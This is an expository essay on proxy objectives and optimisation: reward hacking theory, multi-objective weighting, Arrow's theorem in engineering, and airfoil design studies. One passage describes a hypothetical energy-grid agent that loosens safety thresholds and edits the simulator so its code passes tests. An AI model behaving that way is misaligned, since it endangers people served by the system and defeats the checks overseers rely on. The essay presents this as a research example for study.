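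Most design searches choose from a finite list, so this result applies to them, but it has little practical use because the construction starts from the true reward, which the designers don't have. If the list is long, a proxy built another way will almost certainly put some pairs of designs in the wrong order. For normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.99 between proxy and true value, about 4.5 per cent of all pairs are in the wrong order, or about 220 pairs among a hundred designs.

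An accurate objective can fail in a similar way if the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulator exploitable if it makes one policy look better than another when the reverse is true in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, and that the guarantee finite sets provide for rewards doesn't extend to simulators. But if designers tolerate small errors, the simulator is safe up to some planning horizon.

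A hackable proxy may still do no harm, because one reversal anywhere makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find the policies involved. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. They note that a proxy for washing dishes might score solving climate change badly, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to do that. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. It occurs when a proxy correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy did. This definition is more useful for deciding whether to run a search. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, battery volume is a hackable proxy wherever the search begins. If the result is compared with the starting design, the search does damage from (4, 4) but not from (1, 1).

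### The geometry of the turning point

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far along that direction its point lies. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much the two rewards differ, and if it is zero, they rank all policies identically.

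The possible phone designs form a triangle, and the proxy points along the battery axis. This geometry requires the true value to be a weighted sum instead of the earlier sum of square roots.

| True value | Angle to proxy | At (4, 4) | At (6, 4) | At (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 27° | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| a + b | 45° | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| a + 2b | 63° | 12 | 14 | 10 |

Inside the triangle, the search moves straight in the proxy's direction, and the true value rises as long as the angle between the proxy's direction and its own is below 90 degrees. At the edge, the search has to turn 45 degrees to stay within the budget. If the true value is a + 2b, its direction is 63 degrees from the proxy's, on the opposite side from the turn. After the turn, the search is moving at 108 degrees to the true value's direction, so the true value falls. In a polytope with many faces, the search may turn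 many times. Each turn reduces the proxy gain per unit of distance and adds a risk that the true value will start to fall.

To estimate how often this happens, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random networks of states. For each, they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to get proxies at various distances from it. The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This figure is for random rewards and counts falls of any size. Designers don't choose proxies or make mistakes at random, so the rate in practice could be higher or lower.

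The geometry also gives a stopping rule for designers who know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. When the search moves at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward could be falling if φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, so the rule is to stop at that point. Equivalently, the search stops when the proxy gain per unit of distance, as a share of its maximum, drops below sin θ. In the triangle, that share drops from 1 to 0.71 at the edge, so the rule stops the search at (6, 4) if θ is above 45 degrees and otherwise lets it continue.

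In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. If designers allow for an angle θ of 63 degrees and the true value turns out to be 2a + b, they stop at a value of 16 when they could have reached 20. If they set θ too low, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, which may be expensive.

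The rule is even more cautious with long lists of designs. For a single choice from a list, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between proxy and true value. At a correlation of 0.71, or 45 degrees, and with normal scores, the rule stops the search when it has excluded only about the lowest-scoring 18 per cent of designs and shifted probability towards the higher-scoring ones among the rest. The average true value is then 0.57 standard deviations above the mean. With the independent normal errors of the previous section, choosing the design with the highest proxy score out of a hundred would give an average of 1.77. The rule stops so early because it is designed to be safe for every true goal within the angle, however unlikely.

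### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* asks how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent to make its objective safe. The objectives it covers score outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. It defines catastrophe using two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true goal. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
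- The primordial value is the best expected result when a fully informed agent maximises an objective that has nothing to do with the true goal. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce them.

The paper assumes that the primordial value is close to zero, on a scale where the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and that the contemporary value is much higher. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V somewhere between the two. Under further assumptions, an objective that avoids catastrophe must contain at least this many bits of information about the true goal:

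(1/p) × D(V, v)

Here v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one with probability v. It measures how hard it is to pick out a good enough outcome. The number p is the probability that a capable agent can bring about the single outcome that is easiest to reach, averaged over the environments it might face. The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so the objective has to list many acceptable alternatives.

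With V = 0.5, v = 0.001 and p = 0.000001, D is about 4 bits and the bound is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is roughly the text of a novel. That is easily manageable, and the bound becomes prohibitive only when its factors are far more extreme. In the paper's main example, a coding agent maintains a company's software, and an outcome is everything the agent will ever observe. The paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

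The estimate of terabytes assumes that almost all outcomes are worth almost nothing. D depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long their full descriptions are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, ten bits are enough to pick out a safe one. For D to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion. This is believable if an outcome can be any string of data that sensors might record, since nearly all such strings are static. But then a short rule against static would exclude nearly all the bad outcomes. The theorem doesn't allow for short rules because it assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the value of every other. Under that assumption, an agent that learned one blackout was bad would learn nothing about whether the next one was.

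A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into known classes whose members all have the same value. The paper argues that p could stay just as small, but it assumes that either every outcome in a class is possible or none is. Suppose instead that a class contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible. The chance that at least one is possible is then 63 per cent, and the factor 1/p drops from a million to 1.6. Broad classes such as "the lights stay on" seem closer to this case.

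In most design searches, nearly all possible outcomes are worthless, but this does little harm because an engineer who gets a useless steel bracket can throw it away. The danger is greater when a program acts on the world directly. The paper describes a hypothetical agent that runs an energy grid's software and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This example has the same structure as the phone example, with the safety margin in place of the loudspeaker.

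### Why limited capability can help

The paper's companion result, Goldilocks' Law, concerns weaker agents. The agent starts from a mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximises λ times the proxy minus the KL divergence from that mixture, so λ sets the search effort. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they serve the true goal.

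The proof uses a proxy that consists of a faint copy of the true reward plus normal noise. As λ rises from zero, the true value at first rises at a rate equal to the strength of the copy times the average variance in true value among the starting policies. A little selection therefore helps, even with a very poor proxy of this kind. The theorem doesn't promise that the gain will be large, or that the proxy a designer actually has will produce one. It also gives no way to find the best λ. (Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top-scoring fraction instead of taking the maximum, are another way to limit selection.)

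This only appears to conflict with the previous section, where a search with independent errors could never end up below the average of all designs. That search began at the average, but the present state of the world is already far better than the average outcome that a powerful agent could bring about, so a return to the average would be a catastrophe.

### What changes if the objective can change

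The information bound also assumes that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns what it can do, which is where the factor 1/p comes from. In the simplest case in the paper, designers who could see which outcomes were possible before stating the objective would need only about D bits, which is 4 bits instead of 4 million with the numbers above. The paper mentions learning people's preferences during operation as a possible remedy, but does not settle when this would prevent catastrophe.

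Design search often allows this kind of revision, as with the shelf bracket. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the condition that the machine must not interfere with people's ability to change its objective. The revision also has to come before a missing constraint causes harm, and on an energy grid the first visible sign of one may be a blackout.

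## Theory and practice: combining several objectives through weights, limits and Pareto fronts

When an objective omits a quality, an obvious remedy is to score that quality too. The search then has several scores for each design and needs a rule for comparing designs.

Suppose an engineer scores three delivery drone designs from 0 to 10 for range and for payload. The glider gets (10, 0) because it flies far but lifts nothing. The crane gets (0, 10) because it lifts a heavy parcel but can't carry it beyond the landing pad. The courier gets (4, 4) and is the only design that can deliver anything.

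One design dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The courier would dominate a drone that scored (3, 4). The Pareto front consists of the designs that no other available design dominates, and all three drones are on it. Dominance doesn't depend on how much range matters compared with payload, so it provides no basis for choosing among the three drones.

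### What a weighted sum can't find

The usual way to choose is by a weighted sum of the scores, with weight w on range and 1 − w on payload. The glider then gets 10w and the crane 10(1 − w), and at least one of these is always 5 or more. The courier gets 4 whatever the weights are, so no weighted sum selects it, even though it is the only useful drone. Maximising range among drones with a payload of at least 4 does select the courier, because the glider fails the payload condition and the crane has less range.

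Das and Dennis (1997) explain the geometry in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. On a chart with one objective on each axis, designs with the same weighted total lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the weights. Maximising the total means moving this line as far outwards as it can go while still touching a design. If the front bulges outwards everywhere, each design on it can be found with some slope, but if the front has a dent (is non-convex), the line stops at the dent's rims and never reaches the designs inside. The courier is in a dent, since the straight line from the glider to the crane passes through (5, 5).

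Das and Dennis also show that evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced designs, even on a front without dents. Suppose a drone's best possible payload at range r is 10 − r²/10, and an engineer tries eleven weights for range, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The last four weights all give the same drone, with range 10 and no payload, and only three give a range between 3 and 9. The engineer could easily conclude from these results that few compromises exist.

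A single score can still select the courier if it doesn't add up the raw numbers. For example, the square roots of the scores add up to 4 for the courier and 3.16 for each of the others. A weighted sum fails here because it trades one score for another at a constant rate. In *Methodological problems in QFD and directions for future development*, Van de Poel (2007) writes that a weighted sum assumes a customer who ranks all combinations consistently, always prefers more, and trades off any two demands at a fixed rate. He considers the fixed rate the strongest assumption and generally implausible. His example is a car buyer who wants both safety and a low price. With fixed weights, an extra step in safety is worth the same amount of money in a very unsafe car as in the safest car on the market.

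The objectives can also be the same quantity under different conditions, such as a wing's drag at several speeds. The weights then set how much each condition counts.

### How more objectives blunt the comparison

Keeping every undominated design, without weighting the objectives, works well when there are two objectives. With many objectives, this eliminates very few designs, because almost every design is best at some objective or combination of objectives.

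Suppose n designs have independent random scores on m objectives, without ties. The expected number of undominated designs, Aₘ(n), follows from a recursion:

A₁(n) = 1, Aₘ(n) = Σₖ Aₘ₋₁(k)/k, summed from k = 1 to n

This follows from sorting the designs from best to worst on the first objective. Only the designs above the k-th can dominate it, and they all beat it on that objective. The k-th design is therefore on the front exactly when none of them also beats it on all the other m − 1 objectives, that is, when it is undominated among the top k on those objectives. On average, Aₘ₋₁(k) of the top k are undominated on those objectives, and each of the k is equally likely to be, so the k-th design is on the front with probability Aₘ₋₁(k)/k.

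Among 100 designs, about 5 are undominated on two objectives, 14 on three, 44 on five and 94 on ten. A search that generates each round of candidates from the undominated ones is therefore selective with two objectives and close to random with ten.

As the number of candidates grows, the share that is undominated falls, though the number on the front keeps rising. *Fast Linear Expected-Time Algorithms for Computing Maxima and Convex Hulls* (Bentley, Clarkson and Levine, 1993) reports an average of 13.2 undominated points with two objectives, 61.6 with three, 268.9 with four and 881.6 with five, in random sets of 65,536 points. Each average covers only ten sets, and the expected values from the recursion are 11.7, 69, 275 and 833. With five objectives, dominance therefore still discards almost 99 per cent of the candidates in a search of this size, but it leaves nearly 900 designs to choose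 from.

Real objectives are seldom independent. The Pareto front is smaller if they tend to rise and fall together and larger if they conflict. In the extreme case where two scores always add up to the same total, no design dominates any other.

When objectives are combined in a weighted sum, the ranking can depend heavily on the weights. Bentley and colleagues describe an analysis of an almanac that rated 329 American metropolitan areas on nine qualities, including climate, housing and health care, and ranked them by the unweighted sum. With different weights, any of 134 areas could have come first, and any of 150 could have come last. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the candidates can therefore come close to choosing the winner directly.

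### What each method makes the designer state

Every method that uses several scores to choose one design needs information that the scores don't contain. The methods differ in what kind of information they need and when the designer has to supply it.

| Method | What the designer must state | Result with the three drones |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A fixed rate of exchange between objectives | The glider or the crane |
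| Limits on all but one objective | Which objective to maximise, and a minimum for each of the others | The courier, if range is maximised and the payload limit is above 0 and no higher than 4 |
| Goal programming | A target for every objective, and how to count shortfalls | Depends on how shortfalls count |
| Value-driven design | A model of what the whole product is worth | The courier, if worth is range times payload |
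| Pareto front | Nothing beforehand, but a choice at the end | All three |

Limits can reach any design on the front, even if the front is dented, but the designer has to guess what is achievable. An engineer who asked for a payload of 5 instead of 4 would get the crane, which has no range. Running the search at several limits traces out the front and shows where such jumps occur.

Goal programming, which Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Robert Ferguson introduced in 1955, minimises the distance to a set of targets. An early engineering use was placing antennas on the second stage of the Saturn V rocket. The designer must choose how to count shortfalls as well as what the targets are. Suppose the targets for the drone are 8 and 8. If the program adds up the shortfalls, all three drones tie with a total of 8. If it ranks the goals by priority with range first, the glider wins because it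 alone reaches the range target. If it minimises the worst single shortfall, the courier wins because its worst is 4, while the other two each have a shortfall of 8.

If the targets are too modest, goal programming can return a dominated design. With targets of 3 and 3, a drone that scores (3, 3) ranks equal to the courier. Decision theorists regard this as a defect, but it has some use when the scores are unreliable. If an evaluator error gives a candidate an absurdly high range score, that candidate gains no advantage over one that just reaches the target, though the error may still let a bad design reach the target.

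Value-driven design replaces separate requirements with an economic model, often of profit, that combines all the important attributes of a system into one figure. James Sturges of Lockheed Martin coined the name in 2006 while setting up a committee on the subject at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Supporters hope it will reduce cost overruns in large aerospace projects. It is controversial among systems engineers, who normally work from performance requirements.

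Suppose the drones' revenue is proportional to range times payload. The courier then earns 16 and the others earn nothing. The designer no longer has to invent weights, but has to know how the product makes money. The model is still a proxy, because it leaves out whatever people want that doesn't show up in profit.

Engineers use weights again when a project splits the work by component. They derive each component's objective from the value model by calculating how much the total changes when one attribute changes slightly. At the courier's scores, an extra point of either range or payload adds 4, so the two weights are equal. If a team applied those weights to every design, the glider would score 40 and the courier 32. The weights are valid only near the design that produced them, so engineers have to recalculate them as the design changes.

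### Whether Arrow's theorem applies to engineering design

People who disagree over weights may want to vote instead. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can always meet four reasonable conditions. The method must produce a consistent ranking from any set of individual rankings, and no individual may dictate the result. If everyone prefers A to B, the group must too. The group's order of A and B must depend only on how individuals order those two, a condition known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

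When engineering criteria are treated as voters, a majority vote can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, compares four products of increasing power on weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Weight ranks three of them a, b, d; power-to-weight ratio ranks them b, d, a; and cost ranks them d, a, b. Two of the three criteria rank a above b, two rank b above d, and two rank d above a.

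George Hazelrigg, an early proponent of what became value-driven design, argued in 1996 that the theorem matters greatly for engineering. In his view, customers as a group have no collective satisfaction. He criticized methods such as quality function deployment, a popular way to convert weighted customer demands into engineering targets. Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer (2013), in *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering*, quote him as saying that such methods "are logically inconsistent and can lead to highly erroneous results".

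Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem has "only indirect application", because engineers compare degrees of preference, whereas voters only rank the options. They also argued that in nearly all engineering criteria, less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better, which would rule out circular rankings. Gaertner's example refutes this second argument, since all three of its criteria take one of those forms. It doesn't affect the first, because an engineer who knows the weights in kilograms and the costs in euros can use those amounts instead of counting how many criteria favour each design.

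Maarten Franssen sided with Hazelrigg in 2005, arguing that combining criteria has the same structure as combining votes. Jacobs and colleagues think much of the dispute comes from unstated assumptions about the information available. They restate the theorem for design scores and collect the known results. Acceptable ways of combining scores exist if the engineer can compare them across criteria. Without such comparisons, finer measurement helps only if the criteria have scales with a true zero and no negative values, such as mass and price. Multiplying such values gives a ranking that doesn't depend on the units. Jacobs and colleagues expect full comparability to be very rare in practice, partly because many people refuse to trade values such as safety against anything else.

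They also give an example of what goes wrong when scores are little more than ranks. A team rates three concepts for a production process on four criteria, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then by rank, with 3 points for the best concept, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the worst.

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 → 2 | 5 → 3 | 2 → 1 |
| Safety | 5 → 3 | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 |
| Controllability | 4 → 2 | 5 → 3 | 2 → 1 |
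| Revenue | 1 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 4 → 3 |
| Total | 14 → 8 | 13 → 9 | 11 → 7 |

The order on every criterion stays the same, but the winner changes from A to B, because A's four-point lead in safety shrinks to two. An automated search can produce the same reversal if it rescales each score by the best and worst candidates found so far. One extreme new candidate then stretches the scale and can reverse the order of two other designs. This violates the independence condition, and fixed scales prevent it.

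It is less clear how often such violations matter. In *Rank Ordering Engineering Designs*, Dym, Wood and Scott (2002) defend the Borda count, which awards points by rank. They accept that losing independence is devastating in theory but doubt that it is in practice. To test voting rules, McComb, Goucher-Lambert and Cagan (2017), in *Impossible by design?*, had 51 students rate ceramic drinking mugs, discarded 15 students' ratings for inconsistency, and simulated teams of 3 to 15 people ranking 3 to 6 mugs. The Borda count met Arrow's conditions in about 40 per cent of cases. Plurality voting, in which each person names only a favourite, met them in fewer than 5 per cent. The best rule was Copeland's, which compares the options in pairs and counts wins minus losses. The test was strict, since a case failed if adding or removing mugs changed the order of any of the others, even at the bottom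 of the ranking.

McComb and colleagues argue that the theorem applies early in a project, while the team still disagrees about what to measure, and stops applying once the team agrees on criteria and scales. That seems the most useful reading for automated search. An evaluator that returns one number can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because its formula already fixes the exchange rates between objectives. But the theorem rules out any generally fair way of deriving those rates from the rankings of people who disagree.

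### Google's guidance for AlphaEvolve

Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a 2026 guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends starting with a weighted sum of rescaled metrics. It recommends sums over ratios because ratios are numerically unstable. A search using that default would pass over the courier.

Users can instead return several named metrics. AlphaEvolve then keeps the best program on each metric, maintains a Pareto front, and picks parents for new programs from across the metrics. It still reports progress using one headline score. If that score is a weighted sum, a program like the courier may survive and be used as a parent without ever counting as the best.

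Google Cloud recommends three to five metrics, because with more than that almost every program is undominated and "the search wanders". In the recursion, the share of undominated programs also rises as metrics are added, but there is no sharp threshold. With five independent metrics, 44 programs in a hundred are already undominated.

For goals without a formula, the guide suggests showing an expert pairs of outputs, recording which one the expert prefers, and fitting a logistic regression to the choices. It warns against using a language model's raw ratings as the live score because they are slow, noisy and quickly reward-hacked. The fitted model can also mislead, because a plain logistic regression scores designs by a weighted sum. If an expert preferred the courier to both the glider and the crane, a regression given only those two choices and the raw scores could fit them only with range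 and payload weights that sum to a negative number. Equal negative weights would fit, and the highest-scoring drone would then have no range and no payload. Adding squared terms, or comparisons that show more of each to be better, would expose the error.

The firmest advice, from Google Cloud, is to make correctness a pass-or-fail condition outside the score. A program that gives wrong answers gets a failure score, however fast or cheap it is. Google Cloud calls this the primary defence against gaming the metric.

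### What a hard condition blocks and what it moves elsewhere

Suppose a search for a fast sorting program uses the score 100 × (share of tests passed) − (milliseconds taken). A correct program that takes 60 milliseconds scores 40. A program that returns every list unchanged takes 1 millisecond and passes the 45 per cent of tests whose lists are already sorted, so it scores 44 and ranks higher. If the search instead rejects any program that fails a test, the second program is excluded however fast it runs.

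A penalty is weaker than a hard limit, because a design that misses the limit can still win if it does well enough on the other objective. Google Cloud suggests penalties for holding one objective to a limit while optimising another. If the drone search maximises range and deducts one point for each point of payload below 4, the glider scores 6 and beats the courier's 4. The courier wins only if the deduction exceeds 1.5 points per point of missing payload, and the designer can't calculate that figure without knowing what a glider can do.

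A hard condition that gives every failing candidate the same score also hides which ones nearly passed. Where only one candidate in a million passes, this leaves almost no information to guide the search. One solution is to rank failing candidates by how far they miss, but to place all of them below every candidate that passes.

A hard condition removes a failure completely only if the check tests exactly what is required, as when a program verifies a matrix-multiplication scheme exactly. Most conditions are themselves proxies, and a large search finds their rare gaps, as it does with any evaluator. Suppose that the sorting programs must pass 1,000 random tests, and that a program which is wrong on 1 per cent of lists runs faster than any correct one. Such a program has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. If a search tried a million of them, with errors in different places, about 43 would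 pass and the fastest of these would win. The search can no longer trade correctness for speed openly, but it still selects for errors that the tests miss.

Limits on physical quantities have a similar weakness, because a design scores no better for staying well within the limit. The shelf bracket's stress went right up to its limit, and any search for the lightest acceptable design will tend to do the same. If the simulator's errors are as likely to be too low as too high, a bracket at the limit has about an even chance of exceeding it in reality. The search makes this more likely, because designs whose stress the simulator underestimates can be lighter and still pass. The engineer therefore has to include a safety margin when setting the limit.

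A condition protects only the quality it applies to. With the phone's loudspeaker fixed at 4 cubic centimetres, a search that can also change the thickness of the case will thin the walls to fit more battery, unless somebody has set a minimum thickness.

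## Computed engineering studies: airfoils optimised for the conditions they were tested at

An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing. Lift is the force the air exerts on it at right angles to the flow, and drag is the force along the flow, which the aircraft must overcome to keep moving. To compare wings of different sizes at different speeds, engineers divide both forces by the wing area and the pressure of the oncoming air, which gives a lift coefficient and a drag coefficient. A drag polar plots the drag coefficient at each lift coefficient.

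An aircraft operates over a stretch of this curve, because it needs a higher lift coefficient when it flies slowly or carries more weight. The true goal is therefore low drag over a range of conditions. But each run of a flow simulation gives the drag at only one condition, so the proxy is the drag at the conditions the engineer picks, usually combined in a weighted sum, and it leaves out the drag at all other conditions.

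### One bump for each tested condition

In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) tried this proxy on the DAE-11, an airfoil Drela had designed by traditional methods in 1987 for the human-powered aircraft Daedalus. The computer altered the shape by adding sine waves to the upper and lower surfaces. The height of each wave was one design variable, so more variables allowed finer detail. On a modest workstation, the flow solver could calculate how drag responded to hundreds of variables with almost no extra computation.

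With 40 variables and no constraint except a fixed lift coefficient, the search soon produced a very thin airfoil that nobody could build. After several attempts, Drela settled on constraints that fixed the thickness at the two places where the wing's spars had to fit, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the pitching moment, which twists the wing and would otherwise have required a heavier structure.

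The first search with these constraints minimised drag at a lift coefficient of 1.25. Drag fell as the number of free variables rose from 5 to 40, then levelled off. The paper reports a 13 per cent reduction, from 0.0994 to 0.0836, but that is a fall of about 16 per cent. Both values also appear to have a misplaced decimal point, since the axis of the accompanying graph runs from 0.0080 to 0.0100.

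The rest of the polar showed that the airfoil had become worse for practical use. Each time the number of variables increased, the gain covered a narrower range of lift coefficients, eventually close to zero. Drela then repeated the search with two and with six tested conditions, giving more weight to the higher lift coefficients.

| Lift coefficients tested | Variables needed to approach the optimum | Bumps on the surface | Comparison with the original DAE-11 |
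|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 40 | 1 | Better only very close to 1.25 |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 60 | 2 | Better near both values, clearly worse away from them |
| Six values from 0.8 to 1.6 | 90 | 6 | Slightly better at lower lift, with small ripples in the drag between tested values |

The bumps reduce a kind of drag that occurs on slow wings. The thin layer of air next to the surface starts out smooth, separates from it partway back, becomes turbulent and then reattaches. The pocket of slow air underneath is called a separation bubble, and the mixing as the flow reattaches causes drag. A bump of the right height fills the pocket, so the flow reattaches with little mixing.

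The bubble moves along the surface when the lift coefficient changes, but the bump is fixed. At lower lift, the air is still smooth when it reaches the bump, where it separates and forms a bigger bubble than it would without the bump. At higher lift, the flow turns turbulent well ahead of the bump, which increases friction and soon makes the wing stall. With six bumps, one is in the right place at each of the six tested conditions. Halfway between two tested conditions, the bubble lies in a valley between bumps and causes the usual drag.

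The evaluator gave the correct drag for the tested conditions, so it didn't cause the problem. Drela found the problem by using the same program to compute drag at lift coefficients that the objective didn't include. This held-out check took little computation compared with the search.

Even the six-point airfoil was not ready to build. Its sharply curved trailing edge, the hollow on its upper surface and the changes of curvature on its lower surface would have been difficult to make with the light construction of a human-powered aircraft. The designer would have had to add constraints and run the search again. Drela concludes that optimising an airfoil "is still an iterative cut-and-try undertaking", but with the designer revising the problem statement instead of the shape.

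### The transonic case

Drela's second example is the RAE 2822, a standard test airfoil for jet aircraft. When a wing flies close to the speed of sound, the air over its top goes faster than sound and then slows abruptly in a shock wave, which adds drag. The first search minimised drag at Mach 0.74 (74 per cent of the speed of sound) and held the airfoil's thickness constant at one point, 35 per cent of the way back from the leading edge. Drag fell by 40 per cent, but the airfoil became thinner on average over the spar box, the wide hollow beam that carries the wing's load, and was no longer suitable for a jet transport.

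Drela replaced the thickness constraint with one on the average strain in the spar box when the wing bends, which roughly fixes the box's average thickness. The search then reduced the drag coefficient by 37 per cent, from 0.0178 to 0.0112, and removed the shock. But it put a deep hollow in the airfoil's underside in front of the box, which might be impractical.

The drag reduction was also partly misleading, because most of it occurred close to Mach 0.74. At lower speeds the new airfoil had considerably more drag than the old one, and at higher speeds a strong shock formed and drag rose rapidly. The cause was again a slight bump, which this time slowed the air gradually enough to prevent a shock at the tested speed.

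Optimising for four speeds between Mach 0.68 and 0.76 produced an attractive improvement on the original airfoil, though the hollow remained and the trailing edge was rather thin. The new airfoil had a bump for each tested speed, but the bumps were much milder than those on the DAE-11.

### How many conditions a search needs

From these cases, Drela proposed that the number of tested conditions must grow in proportion to the number of design variables. More variables let the search shape finer details, which can suit narrower ranges of conditions, so the tested conditions have to be closer together. Similarly, in curve fitting, a formula with forty free coefficients can pass exactly through six points and take almost any values between them.

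Testing each candidate airfoil at more conditions takes a lot of computation, because each condition adds another flow simulation. One alternative is to limit the curvature of the surface, but that amounts to using fewer design variables. Nobody knows the right number in advance, and with too few, the search may miss much better designs.

Drela also lists what optimisation does well. It quickly suggests directions for improvement when a designer's intuition no longer helps. It can handle unusual requirements from outside aerodynamics, such as the strain in the spar box, if someone can state them precisely. It also suits products that actually operate at several distinct conditions, and problems where outside constraints leave few variables free.

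Three years later, Li, Huyse and Padula (2001) turned the proposed rule into a theorem in a NASA report, *Robust Airfoil Optimization to Achieve Consistent Drag Reduction Over a Mach Range*. Suppose a search with m shape variables minimises a weighted sum of the drag at r conditions. For each condition, the gradient is the list of m numbers that describes how drag responds to a small change in each variable. At the optimum, the weighted gradients add up to zero, so any one of them can be worked out from the other r − 1. If r is no larger than m, some change of shape must therefore be at right angles to all the gradients.

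A small step of size t in that direction changes drag at the tested conditions only in proportion to t². At an untested condition whose gradient isn't also at right angles to the step, drag changes in proportion to t, so a step one way or the other will lower it. In suitable units, a step of 0.01 from the supposed optimum lowers drag by 0.01 at the untested condition and raises it by about 0.0001 at the tested ones. Ruling out such steps requires at least m + 1 tested conditions.

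The theorem doesn't say how large the missed improvement is, or that the optimised airfoil is worse than the one the search started from. Li and colleagues' own experiments suggest that too few conditions can still give a good design. They optimised an airfoil with 20 variables at only four speeds between Mach 0.7 and 0.8, then measured its drag at 24 speeds in that range. They compared three methods:

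- The ordinary method minimises a weighted sum of the drag at the four speeds.
- Their new profile method changes the shape at each step so that drag falls by about the same percentage at all four speeds, while altering the shape as little as possible.
- A method by Huyse and Lewis shifts the four speeds at random before each step.

| Method | Average drag reduction | Smallest reduction at any of the 24 speeds |
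|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 81.1% | 46.2% |
| Profile method | 69.7% | 1.4% |
| Randomly shifted speeds | 82.6% | 49.6% |

The weighted sum produced dips in drag at the four tested speeds, as the theory predicts, while the profile method gave a smooth drag curve. But the weighted-sum design had lower drag across the whole range. The profile method stops when no small change helps at every tested speed, and here it stopped too early. Its advantage is that each intermediate design improves on the last, so a designer can halt the search at any time. The dips appeared only late in the weighted-sum search, and the 25th of its 32 designs had none.

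These results come from an easier problem than Drela's. The starting airfoil, the NACA 0012, left a lot of room for improvement, and the simulation ignored the air's viscosity, so there were no separation bubbles to fill. Still, random shifting gave the best figures in the table with only four simulations per step. It changes the tested speeds from step to step, so a bump that helps at only one exact speed is of little use.

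### A different objective instead of more conditions

The mathematician Cathleen Morawetz proved that if an airfoil near the speed of sound has no shock in frictionless flow, a small change in speed will produce one. Minimising drag at a fixed speed therefore tends to produce a fragile design. Poole, Allen and Rendall (2017), in *Objective Function and Constraints for Robust Transonic Aerofoil Optimization*, tried to avoid this by maximising an aircraft's range. For a jet with a given amount of fuel, range is roughly proportional to speed times lift divided by drag. Their search could vary both speed and shape while keeping total lift constant, so a weak shock might be acceptable if it came with more speed. The method needs only one flow simulation per candidate.

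The first attempt failed, and all the optimised airfoils were again free of shocks. The objective left out induced drag, which every real wing produces because its span is limited, and which rises with the square of the lift coefficient. An airfoil simulation treats the wing as infinitely long, so very high lift coefficients carried no such penalty. After Poole and colleagues added a term for induced drag, the search settled on a higher speed, about Mach 0.79, where the airfoils had a shock. These airfoils had less drag than the starting airfoil at every speed tested, and they did better away from their design speed than airfoils optimised for low drag at one or two speeds.

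This depended on the size of the new term. The value that worked corresponds to a wing whose span is about three times its average width. When the value corresponded to a ratio of 21, the search generally went back to shock-free designs. Airliner wings have a ratio of about 10, but Poole and colleagues did not try a value between these two. The comparison also favours their method, because all the airfoils were tested at higher lift than the drag-minimised ones had been optimised for.

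### Wings with hundreds of variables

Lyu, Kenway and Martins optimised a complete airliner-sized wing in *Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark* (2015), using 720 shape variables and a simulation that included viscosity and turbulence. Optimising for a single cruise condition reduced drag by 8.5 per cent, from 199.7 to 182.8 counts (a count is 0.0001 of drag coefficient). It also gave the outer wing an unrealistically sharp leading edge, which makes the flow likely to separate in other conditions. The wing tip was only 3.3 per cent as thick as it was wide, because the constraints allowed the thickness to fall to a quarter of its original value and the objective didn't include structural weight. When Lyu and colleagues ruled out thinning, drag rose by five counts.

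They then averaged the drag over five conditions: normal cruise, 10 per cent more and less lift, and slightly higher and lower speed. The resulting wing had about two counts more drag at normal cruise, but it performed well over a wider range of speeds and lifts, and its leading edge was less sharp. They note that improving the edge further would require testing a low-speed condition as well.

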